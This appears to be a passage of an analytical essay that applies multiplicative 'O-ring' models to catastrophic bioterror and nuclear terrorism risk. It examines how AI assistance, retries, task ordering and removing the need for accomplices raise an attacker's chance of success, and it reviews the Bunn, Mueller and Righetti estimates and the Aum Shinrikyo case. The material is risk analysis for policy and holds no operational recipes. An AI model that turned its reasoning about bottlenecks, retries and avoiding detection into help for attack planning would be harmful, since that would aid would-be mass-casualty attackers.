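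The study by Benmelech and colleagues is weak evidence about a scientist who might build a weapon. They used education, age and past involvement in terrorism as signs of quality, none of which measures the ability to complete a long technical project. Their result is a correlation, and they mention that unemployment could also matter because people without work spend more time in places where recruiters can find them. The study also concerns volunteers for organisations in a national conflict, whose motives may differ greatly from those of a lone actor who wants to kill as many people as possible.

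Bengali independence activists who turned to violence were better educated than the general population but less educated than the activists who stayed peaceful. The comparison with peaceful activists is the better test of whether able people choose violence once they care about a cause. It suggests that abler people are less likely to do so, though the evidence comes from one movement and concerns ordinary political violence.

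Amodei bases his own argument mainly on his judgement about the character and careers of highly trained people. He adds that a process lasting months may take more patience than most disturbed people have, so the state of mind that makes a person want to kill could also lower their q. But he gives two exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. There can be such exceptions even if q and the wish to kill are negatively related, and when success requires high skill, a few of them can account for most of the danger.

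In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), Jeff Kaufman argues that past terrorists may be the wrong people to study. He worries about people who believe the world would be better without humans. Most of them would see a smaller attack as pointless suffering, so they would be missing from the historical record until causing extinction seemed feasible. He thinks such views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work carefully in secret for years. That would make skill and intent positively correlated within this group. Kaufman gives no data for this claim. A reader replied, also without data, that people with precise, logical worldviews seem to oppose extinction quite consistently.

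## How AI assistance changes a project with many requirements

Suppose an AI tool raises an actor's chance of success, q, by a fifth at each of the ten independent tasks in a project. The actor becomes about six times as likely to complete the project, because 1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2. If q was 0.50 for each task, it is now 0.60, and the project goes from about one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 165. So a tool that looks only mildly helpful in tests of single tasks can make the whole project several times as likely to succeed. Actors who are already good at the tasks gain less, since a q above 0.83 can't rise by a fifth.

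Now suppose the tool perfects nine of the ten tasks but doesn't help with the tenth, at which the actor succeeds 1 percent of the time. The whole project then succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the actor previously had a 50 percent chance of success at each of the other nine tasks, the project's chance of success was about one in 51,000. AI has made success about 500 times as likely, but the tenth task still limits it to 1 percent.

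An AI tool can multiply a weak actor's chance of finishing a project by more than a strong actor's, while adding fewer percentage points to it. If AI halves the failure rate at all ten tasks, an actor who started with a 50 percent chance of success at each task becomes 58 times as likely to finish the project, but still finishes only 5.6 percent of the time. An actor who started with a 90 percent chance at each task goes from finishing 35 percent of the time to 60 percent.

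The formula also implies that help with some tasks makes the others more worth working on. Raising the tenth task from 1 to 2 percent would have added about 0.002 percentage points to the chance of success before AI perfected the other nine, but adds one percentage point afterwards. Kremer describes the opposite effect, in which bad work at two tasks gives people less reason to get good at the rest. His basic model doesn't cover what people do with the time AI saves them.

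### Time freed for the remaining tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limited supply of time to Kremer's function. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economics of automation, goes through their model step by step. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it times a, the worker's productivity. If the worker divides the time equally, each task has quality ah/n, and output is that number multiplied by itself n times. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over m tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − m, and output becomes

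θᵐ × (ah / (n − m))ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The second part is what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, in which the worker does fewer things and does each better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so has more attention for a difficult negotiation.

The focus mechanism can have a large effect. Suppose a person does ten tasks, each with a quality q of 0.50 when the time is spread evenly, and machines take over two of them, also at 0.50. The machines are no better than the person, so without the focus mechanism the project's chance of success would not change. But the person now has 25 percent more time for each of the other eight tasks, which raises q on each to 0.625 and makes the project about six times as likely to succeed. Even machines with a quality of 0.21 would leave the person slightly better off. A test that compared AI with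 the person on those two tasks alone would miss this benefit, because it would show the AI performing no better than the person at 0.50 and worse at 0.21.

Several machines can also be adopted at once. In the same example, 1,000 attempts produce an expected 1 success or so with no machines, about 2.5 with one, 6 with two, 12 with three, 21 with four and 31 with five. The first machine adds 1.5 successes and the fifth adds ten, so if every machine costs the same, buying all five may be worthwhile even when buying only one is not. Gans and Goldfarb find that adoption can therefore jump even when the machines improve gradually.

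*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a different reason for jumps. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. When a firm can automate only a few tasks in a related group, workers still do some of those few by hand because the practice helps them with the others, and output barely changes. The larger gain comes when the firm automates the rest. If the same holds for misuse, a long period in which AI seems to make little difference would be weak evidence about what the next improvement will do.

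The focus mechanism works only when lack of time limits quality. That is more likely for a busy expert than for a beginner, who may not know how to use the extra hours. In the model, quality also rises in proportion to time, so with five machines the person in the example does everything that remains perfectly. In practice, the returns to extra time usually shrink well before that point.

### Runs of steps done by AI

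The order of the tasks affects the result in the model of Demirer and colleagues, but not in Kremer's basic model or in Gans and Goldfarb's. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm can get a step done in three ways. A person can do it, AI can do it and a person check the result, or AI can do it as part of what they call a chain, a run of consecutive steps in which a person checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then read only the draft.

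If the steps in a chain fail independently, the probability that one attempt succeeds is the product of the chain's q's. The worker reruns the chain until it works, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by that product.

In the main example, a person needs 25 units of time for the first of three steps and 6 for the second. AI's chances of completing the three steps successfully are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, and checking the final result takes 4 units. If each step is assigned separately, the first two take less time when the person does them, and the whole job takes 35.4 units. Giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 units on average, although about three in four attempts fail. AI is given the second step despite its low chance of success because having a person do it would interrupt AI's sequence of steps, which would add more work than the extra failures do.

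The order of a project's steps can determine whether AI is worth using at all. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does all four by hand, but if the steps AI does well are adjacent, AI does both and a person checks once. Some evidence from documented business processes fits this, since the steps that AI carries out form consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. Estimates of misuse could therefore also be misleading if they count the steps AI can do but ignore their order.

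The model suits reports and spreadsheets, where a person can look at the end product and a failure wastes only time. The value of trying again depends on these two conditions, and harmful projects often lack at least one of them.

### Trying a task again

Kremer lets firms repeat the whole production process as often as they like, but a worker gets only one go at each task. If an actor gets k independent tries at a task, the chance of success rises from q to

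1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

because the task now fails only if every try fails. Three tries at 0.50 give 0.875. Over ten tasks that comes to 26 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for one try each.

Repeating the whole project three times gives only a 0.3 percent chance of success, and reaching 26 percent would take more than 300 repetitions. The gap is large because someone who checks each task before going on can keep the work that succeeded and redo only what failed. Retries and checks between stages therefore raise the chance of success far more together than either does alone.

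Kremer discusses checks under sequential production, where workers can spot a mistake and stop work on a spoiled item. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. This saved Rembrandt's time but didn't rescue a spoiled painting. Kremer discusses backups among the paper's extensions, using the example of two pilots, and notes that with a backup it is best to pair the strongest workers with the weakest, the opposite of his main result. By the same reasoning, an AI backup should add most at the tasks a person is worst at. If it independently succeeds half the time, it halves the failure rate, which raises a q of 0.50 to 0.75 but a q of 0.90 only to 0.95.

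The retry formula assumes that every failure leads to another try. In practice the actor has to notice the failure, be able to afford another try, and not be caught because of it. Let s be the chance that all of this holds after a failed try. With up to three tries, the chance of success at a task is

q × [1 + (1 − q)s + (1 − q)²s²]

and for ten tasks with a q of 0.50 the results are:

| Chance that a failure leads to another try (s) | Success at each task | Success at all ten |
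|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.875 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.83 | 15% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.66 | 1.5% |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.1% |

A one-in-five risk of being caught after each failure reduces the chance of finishing by more than two thirds, and so does a one-in-five risk of overlooking each failure. Novices are especially likely to overlook failures, since telling a good answer from one that is wrong but sounds right takes some knowledge of the subject. AI could also help with checking, but it may miss its own earlier errors.

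AI systems themselves have trouble where failure is hard to see. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs by older and newer AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. The newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked, but they still seemed to struggle without clear feedback or when they had to search for relevant information. A program that crashes gives feedback within seconds, but faults in some other kinds of work appear only much later, sometimes only when someone uses the finished product.

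Repeated tries are also less independent than the formula assumes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of tests in which the research organisation METR ran the same AI agent on the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half, so its average q is 0.50 but retries don't help. The real figures lie between that extreme and independence, so retries help, but less than one would calculate from the average q.

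### One tool, one person, fewer tasks

A human specialist who joins a project usually improves one or two tasks, while a general-purpose AI model may improve nearly all of them at once. Demirer and colleagues represent this by writing AI's chance of success at each step as α to the power d, where α is the quality of the AI and d is the difficulty of the step. The difficulties of the steps in a chain add up. If α rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of success rises from 90 to 95 percent for a step with a difficulty of one, but from 12 to 36 percent for a chain with a total difficulty of 20. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a better model raises every q by a similar proportion, at least for tasks that involve reading, planning or writing code. This guess is less reasonable for tasks that someone has to do by hand.

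The drawback of using one tool for every task is that a single error can affect them all. Suppose an AI model misunderstands a ten-task project half the time and then gets every task wrong, but otherwise gets every task right. Its q is 0.50 for each task, so the product rule gives a 0.1 percent chance of finishing the project, when the real chance is 50 percent. If the model repeats its misunderstanding on every try, then allowing three tries per task or having the model check its own work doesn't raise that chance. When errors are shared, the product rule underestimates the chance of success on a first attempt, and the retry formula overestimates how much later attempts help.

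AI may also let one person do the work of a team. In the earlier example of two people with opposite strengths, dividing ten tasks between them raised the chance of finishing from 1.8 to 35 percent. If AI does one person's five weak tasks as well as the partner would, that person has the same 35 percent chance without recruiting anyone.

Recruiting people is also a requirement, though the usual lists of technical steps leave it out. If a project needs four recruits, and each has a 0.90 chance of joining and staying silent, the chance that all four do so is 66 percent. If AI removes the need for recruits, the project becomes about 1.5 times as likely to succeed, even if AI does the work no better than they would have. Developers have reported people using AI in place of recruits for computer crime, as a later section describes.

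A person working with AI still has limited time and must now supervise work in fields they may not understand. AI can explain a practical task but usually can't carry it out, and the laboratory trial discussed later addresses how much explanation helps novices at the bench. Using an AI model could also expose the project, because the company that runs the model may be monitoring how people use it.

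AI can also change which tasks a project requires. In Kremer's account of how firms choose their technology, a higher q leads to more complicated projects, but good advice can make a project simpler. A shopkeeper planning to commission a website for online sales might learn from an AI model that a standard service already includes payment and stock control. This removes several tasks without making the shopkeeper better at any of them. Dropping three of ten tasks, each with a q of 0.50, makes success eight times as likely. Walsh's comparison of scenarios with and without AI kept the steps the same in both, so it would not capture this kind of gain.

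Using AI adds tasks, such as explaining what is wanted and checking the output, which offset some of the gain from the tasks it removes. If each task has a 50% chance of success, removing three makes the project eight times as likely to succeed, but adding a new one that is equally hard reduces that to four times. A simpler project also usually achieves less, so people who switch to simpler means might succeed more often at causing some harm without causing more catastrophes.

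### How success falls with the length of a task

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon to measure how well AI agents handle longer tasks. They give an agent many tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a skilled person. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In their data, this horizon doubled about every 207 days.

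In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord observes that these results fit a constant hazard fairly well, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in a thousand ten-hour tasks.

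That last figure is the same as for ten O-ring tasks with a q of 0.50, and for the same reason. One of Ord's explanations is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. If he is right, AI agents would be the best evidence yet that the product rule describes long projects.

A constant hazard implies that the horizon for 80 percent success is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. The gap has been wider for some newer models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50 percent success and about one hour for 80 percent. If horizons have kept doubling every 207 days, extrapolation puts the best 50 percent horizon at around 40 hours by December. Horizons this long are hard to measure. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours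 or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The curve has a shape parameter that equals one if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls over time. The fitted value was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, the success rate is 0.1 percent with a constant hazard, about 6 percent with a shape of 0.6, and about 20 percent with a shape of 0.37. On short tasks the order reverses, and agents are less reliable than a constant hazard would imply. Ord adds that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates of the horizon for 99 percent success that differ by a factor of 20.

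But Zhao proves that falling curves like these can arise even if the hazard is constant within every task, as long as some tasks are harder than others for their length. Easier tasks make up most of the successes at long durations, so the hazard seems to fall. Pooling skilled and unskilled actors made later tasks look easier for the same reason. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

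Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard were constant within each task, the horizon at which four runs all succeed would be four times shorter than the horizon for one run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on. The inference holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one.

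Zhao tested that condition on an artificial task whose steps a program could check, using two openly available reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of information the models had to read. When the lists were held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to one model and some to the other.

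The experiments used two models and one kind of puzzle, but they bear on the O-ring model's assumption that a task's q is the same in every project. If AI does a step less well as part of a longer project, multiplying success rates from short tests will overestimate its chance of completing a long project in one attempt. Retries and corrections along the way raise the chance of success, and none of these experiments measured which effect is larger in a real project.

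## Estimates that multiply the chances of each step

To quantify the risk of a catastrophic attack, analysts often list its requirements, estimate the chance of meeting each one and multiply those chances. Two scholars did this for nuclear terrorism within a few years of each other, and their estimates of the chance that an attempt would succeed differed by a factor of nearly 60,000.

### Two chains for nuclear terrorism

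In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist John Mueller lists 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome in sequence. The group has to acquire nuclear material, move it, assemble a skilled and loyal team, build a weapon in secret and deliver it. At many of these steps it depends on accomplices who could cheat or betray it. If the group had a 50 percent chance of clearing each barrier, which Mueller considers heavily biased in its favour, its chance of clearing all 20 would be less than one in a million. If the chance at each barrier were one in three, which he finds somewhat more realistic, its overall chance would be less than one in three billion.

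Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two groups in the world are capable of trying and that each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year on average. An attempt can take one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft with inside help, purchase on a black market or supply by a state. Bunn gives each route a share of the attempts and its own chance of success, and on average a group acquires what it needs 20 percent of the time. It then has a 40 percent chance of producing a working weapon, and after that a 70 percent chance of delivering it:

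0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056

With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack somewhere in the world is 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. Bunn offers these numbers as one plausible set and notes that informed observers had put the ten-year chance anywhere from 1 to 50 percent. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called his calculation plausible but rejected a claim of 20 percent a year as about ten times too high. NDU Press (2018) illustrates that a chance of 10 percent a year, if it persisted, would make an attack almost certain within 50 years.

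Bunn's result is much higher than Mueller's because the two estimates differ in how many barriers there are and how hard each one is to pass. Twenty barriers would give Bunn's 5.6 percent if a group passed each one 87 percent of the time. Bunn's three stages would give Mueller's one in a million if each had a chance of about 1 percent. Bunn's four routes don't explain the difference, because each attempt uses only one route and the routes are averaged. His figure would be even higher if every attempt took the best route.

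Bunn and Mueller may also have different groups in mind. Bunn counts only groups sophisticated enough to have some chance of success, and thinks there are one or two. Mueller doubts that any group comes close. According to a response to the sceptics from Harvard's Belfer Center, one of his main claims is that others have exaggerated both the intent and the capability of groups such as al-Qaeda.

The number of attempts matters much less than the chance that each one succeeds. Bunn knew of three to six attempts in 15 years, which would mean a 10 to 20 percent chance per year that a given group makes an attempt. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. If we count only the known attempts, the ten-year chance falls from 29 percent to between 11 and 21 percent. If we keep Bunn's number of attempts but use Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, it falls to about one in 175,000.

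Experience can't settle the disagreement soon. Bunn's numbers imply about a 50 percent chance of no attack in 20 years. Someone who in 2006 thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now, after 20 years without an attack, favour Mueller's by only two to one.

The calculation is more useful for comparing policies than for finding the level of risk. A policy that halves the chance of success at one stage halves the chance for the whole attempt, whether that chance was 5.6 percent or one in a million. Bunn estimates that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent, assuming that both kinds of theft succeed half as often, black-market purchases succeed 40 percent less often and groups are 20 percent less likely to try. He also considers a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely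 to succeed. He reports a ten-year risk of 9.4 percent under that policy, but he mistakenly starts from the yearly 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent per attempt. The correct starting point gives 15 percent.

Bunn thinks groups launch fewer attempts when they rate their prospects as poor, and Mueller thinks anyone who worked through his 20 barriers would be discouraged. If they are right, a new obstacle would reduce the risk in two ways, by making attempts both rarer and less likely to succeed. Help with an existing obstacle would have the opposite effects.

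### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Bunn's example gives every group the same chances, whereas Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More*, let the chances vary with an actor's power. In their model, an actor must pass N independent steps to get from intent to a biological event. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. The number of actors follows a power law, so it falls by a constant factor each time power rises by a constant factor.

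To see how these two curves work against each other, suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who pass each step 10 percent of the time, 100 middling ones who pass half the time and a single strong one who passes 90 percent of the time. If everybody tries once, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps | 10,000 weak actors | 100 middling actors | 1 strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.8 |
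| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The weak actors are the main danger when there are two steps, and the strong actor is when there are ten. The paper's full title asks whether to fear biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments, and in this example the postdocs are the main danger when there are three to seven steps. In Sandberg and Nelson's model too, a powerful actor is the more likely source unless few steps are needed, and when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most.

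Many weak actors can therefore outweigh a few strong ones, but whether they do depends on N, which can't be derived from the model. It also depends on who wants to try, since a government with the means may have strong reasons not to use them. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Mauroni reports in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have argued that work on AI risk concentrates too much on lone attackers and neglects states and terrorist groups.

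### Righetti's estimate for lone actors

Righetti chose lone actors, reasoning that they are among the least able to succeed today and so have the most to gain from AI. The estimate covers one to five people who, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the total risk because it leaves out larger groups and every other kind of biological attack.

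Six parameters multiply to give expected deaths per year:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody stopped them
- the share of those who would also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as acquisition and avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
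- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The AI scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds, each of which a randomised trial would test. In one trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months. In the other, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards.

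The table shows Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them. The last row comes from multiplying them out.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million able | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
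| Share of the yearly risk | 76% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 3% → 18% |

An attack has a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, with or without AI. The chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic in a given year is then 0.15 percent without AI (90 percent interval, 0.02 to 1.4 percent) and 1.05 percent with AI (0.15 to 12.75 percent). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to about 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

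These intervals overlap so much that the top of the first is higher than the central estimate of the second. But much of the uncertainty comes from factors that are the same in both scenarios, such as the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. An error in one of these would move both estimates in the same direction, so the ratio between them, which measures the effect of AI, is probably more reliable than either estimate.

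The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold in the AI scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people have no biology doctorate and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. The central estimates imply about 0.08 attempts a year per million able people before AI and about 0.05 after. Righetti also doubled the attempt rates of the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people will try something that has become more likely to work. Without that doubling, attempts per able person would fall further, and the risk would rise a little more than fourfold.

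On these numbers, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. In the AI scenario, the PhDs' share falls to a fifth. This is the shift from strong to weak actors that Sandberg and Nelson describe.

Righetti also varied the parameters one at a time. If 10 percent of STEM graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead one able graduate in a million tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes together, they would exceed 100,000. Assessing greater ability and greater willingness separately would therefore miss most of that risk.

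Another scenario adds a third threshold, at which AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 because the epidemics are worse.

### How firm the inputs are

The attempt rate is the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti judged that about two past plotters would have pursued an epidemic if they could have, which comes to roughly 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates. Publicly listed plots against US presidents come to about 0.1 a year per million Americans. The estimate of 0.03 lies between these two rates. Nobody knows how many plots never became public. For one toxin, some experts told Righetti that the true number of Americans who intended to use it was more than 30 times what public records suggest.

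Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1 percent (0.01 to 1 percent) without AI and 0.6 percent (0.1 to 3.3 percent) with it. The experts' median alone was 0.2 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. They expected the number of capable people to rise less than fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000.

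That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all 11 reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Individual reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest, and on some parameters one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Their uncertainty grew along the chain, from a range spanning about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of 100 for the risk of an epidemic and a factor of 1,000 for deaths.

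The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. They disagreed even more widely, with answers on laboratory success spanning several orders of magnitude. Many answers implied that biology PhDs were over ten times as likely to succeed as STEM graduates. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months of work, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year.

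By the survey's median estimates, about 35 percent of people willing to spend a month would spend three months, 15 percent would spend six months and 5 percent would spend a year. Combining these answers gives an overall success rate of about 1 percent for STEM graduates and 11 percent for biology PhDs. In Righetti's version of the calculation, fewer than one in ten STEM graduates who start would persist for at least a year, but those who do account for 63 percent of the successes. Righetti infers that AI would have to help novices a great deal within three to six months to make a large difference, because most would give up after that.

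Righetti did not use all of the survey's answers. Respondents thought that between 1 and 100 biology PhDs in a million would attempt an attack in a given year, far above Righetti's figure of 0.3. At 100 per million, the roughly 20,000 PhDs counted as able in the model would mount about two attacks a year, far more than have been recorded. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question. Even so, one person's judgement replaced the survey's answer for a parameter that changes the result in direct proportion.

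Estimates of the number of capable people can differ just as widely. The two counts of capable Americans that Olvera reported for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, tens of thousands and under a hundred, are based on different filters for skill, equipment and unsupervised access. If one person's estimate for each of three filters is six times another's, their totals differ by a factor of 216.

How much AI would raise the risk depends on why so few people are capable today. If the reason is a lack of skill, and only 0.01 percent of STEM graduates could do the laboratory work instead of 1 percent, the present risk would be far lower than Righetti estimates. But AI that crossed the threshold would still add ten percentage points to that share, so STEM graduates alone would bring the yearly risk to about 0.6 percent. If the reason is that few people have the equipment or can work unsupervised,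 the risk would stay low even with AI, because advice from an AI model provides neither.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of multiplied estimates warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by listing many stages and giving each a moderate chance. Each number looks reasonable, or even generous, but their product is tiny. The critics argue that analysts who do this overlook that whoever passes the early stages is likely to pass the later ones, and that there is often more than one way to reach the same end.

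Mueller's calculation is open to both criticisms. A 50 percent chance at every barrier is generous only if a group that has passed the first ten barriers is no better than one that has just started. Suppose one group in a hundred had a 90 percent chance of passing each barrier, while the rest had a 50 percent chance. The average chance of success across all groups would be about one in 800 instead of one in a million, and the capable groups would account for nearly every success. Many of Mueller's barriers also require similar qualities, such as secrecy, loyalty and judgement about accomplices, so a group that is good at passing one is probably good at passing several.

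Alternatives raise a group's chance of success most when they exist at each barrier. A second complete route, independent of the first and just as difficult, would only double the chance, to about two in a million. If the group instead had two independent ways past each of the 20 barriers, each with a 50 percent chance of working, it would pass each barrier 75 percent of the time and succeed about once in 315 attempts. Mueller considers other complete routes and argues that they are even less promising, but he says less about what a group would do if one part of its plan failed.

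Righetti's report contains a rough test of the correlation problem. To check the laboratory estimates, Righetti multiplied success rates derived from error rates in other technical work. For example, surgeons make a mistake in about 3 percent of operations, and 14 steps at that rate would all succeed 65 percent of the time. Righetti notes that this method tends to underestimate the chance of success, because a surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably a good one and should do better than average on the eleventh operation. Several such calculations gave about 13 percent for biology PhDs, close to the survey's 11 percent, but about 0.02 percent for STEM graduates, roughly a fiftieth of the survey's figure.

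Ignoring correlation between the steps would produce this pattern, because it distorts the product of their chances most when the steps are hard. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because Righetti calls both products highly uncertain and the survey could be wrong about novices.

Defenders of the method reply that multiplying conditional chances gives an exact result even when the stages are related, so any error comes from the numbers used. Bunn's estimates are conditional. His 40 percent is the chance that a group which has already acquired nuclear material can make a weapon from it, so it should reflect how capable such a group must be. Righetti likewise wanted the chance of operational success among people who had succeeded in the laboratory, a point several reviewers of an early draft had pressed.

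The reply is correct, but experts often estimate the chance of a step without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of STEM graduates could manage part of the operational work, without specifying that the graduates had already succeeded in the laboratory. Righetti therefore treated the answers, between 1 and 10 percent, as a lower bound.

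The size of the correction is also a matter of judgement. Righetti put operational success at about 20 percent for novices in general and wrote of raising it to 50 percent for those who had managed the laboratory work, but the tables use 26 percent. Using 50 percent would nearly double the yearly risk with AI, to about 2 percent, and put the risk without AI at about 0.19 percent. How much to raise the estimate depends on why people succeed in the laboratory. It should rise more if they succeed through skill and persistence, which should also help them at later stages, than if they were mostly lucky.

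AI also changes who passes the laboratory stage. The one STEM graduate in a hundred who can do the work without AI is probably exceptional in other ways too. When AI raises that number to 11, the typical person who passes is more ordinary and may do worse outside the laboratory. Righetti assumed that this decline roughly cancels the help AI gives with operational planning, so the operational figures in the table don't change. An analyst who raised the chance of success at one stage and left the others alone, without considering the change in who passes, would overestimate the effect of AI.

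Multiplying conditional chances can still give an estimate that is too low, because an actor who fails at one stage may find another way to continue. An analyst has to include the alternative routes separately, as Bunn did for acquisition, or define each stage broadly enough to cover every way of completing it. But an analyst can easily overlook a requirement inside a broad stage such as "produce a working weapon", and leaving out a real obstacle makes the estimate too high.

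After entering their parameters, Righetti's reviewers saw the product and then gave an overall judgement, which let them correct for errors in either direction. Several gave a different figure, but the group medians stayed close to the product. If the reviewers had thought the chain left out important routes or ignored strong correlations, their overall estimates should have been clearly higher. However, having just seen the product may have influenced their judgements.

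## What past attempts show

The estimates in the previous section depended on how many people try to carry out a catastrophic attack and how often they would succeed. The number of past catastrophes reflects only the product of the two. We would expect 0.1 successes in a century if 100 groups tried with a one-in-1,000 chance each, or if one group tried with a one-in-ten chance. In both cases there would most likely be no catastrophe, so we can't tell from rarity alone whether few people try or most attempts fail.

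The conjunctive explanation and its main rival overlap, because motive is one of the requirements. They differ on whether the other requirements still make success unlikely for somebody determined to meet them. Failed attempts are useful evidence because they show that somebody tried, and may show what stopped them. Cases where one actor tried two kinds of project, or two very different actors tried the same kind, are also useful.

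In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread an airborne biological weapon: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. He seems to have made that last change after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI that draws on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, puts the cult's wealth at an estimated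 $1 billion. So a lack of motive or money can't explain much about what happened next.

Most of what researchers know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from the cult's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, draws on interviews and correspondence with them. It describes the biological programme as a failure and the chemical programme as even more capable than the Tokyo subway attack suggested (main observations reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). The subway attack injured more than 6,000 people. As far as anyone knows, the biological attacks harmed nobody.

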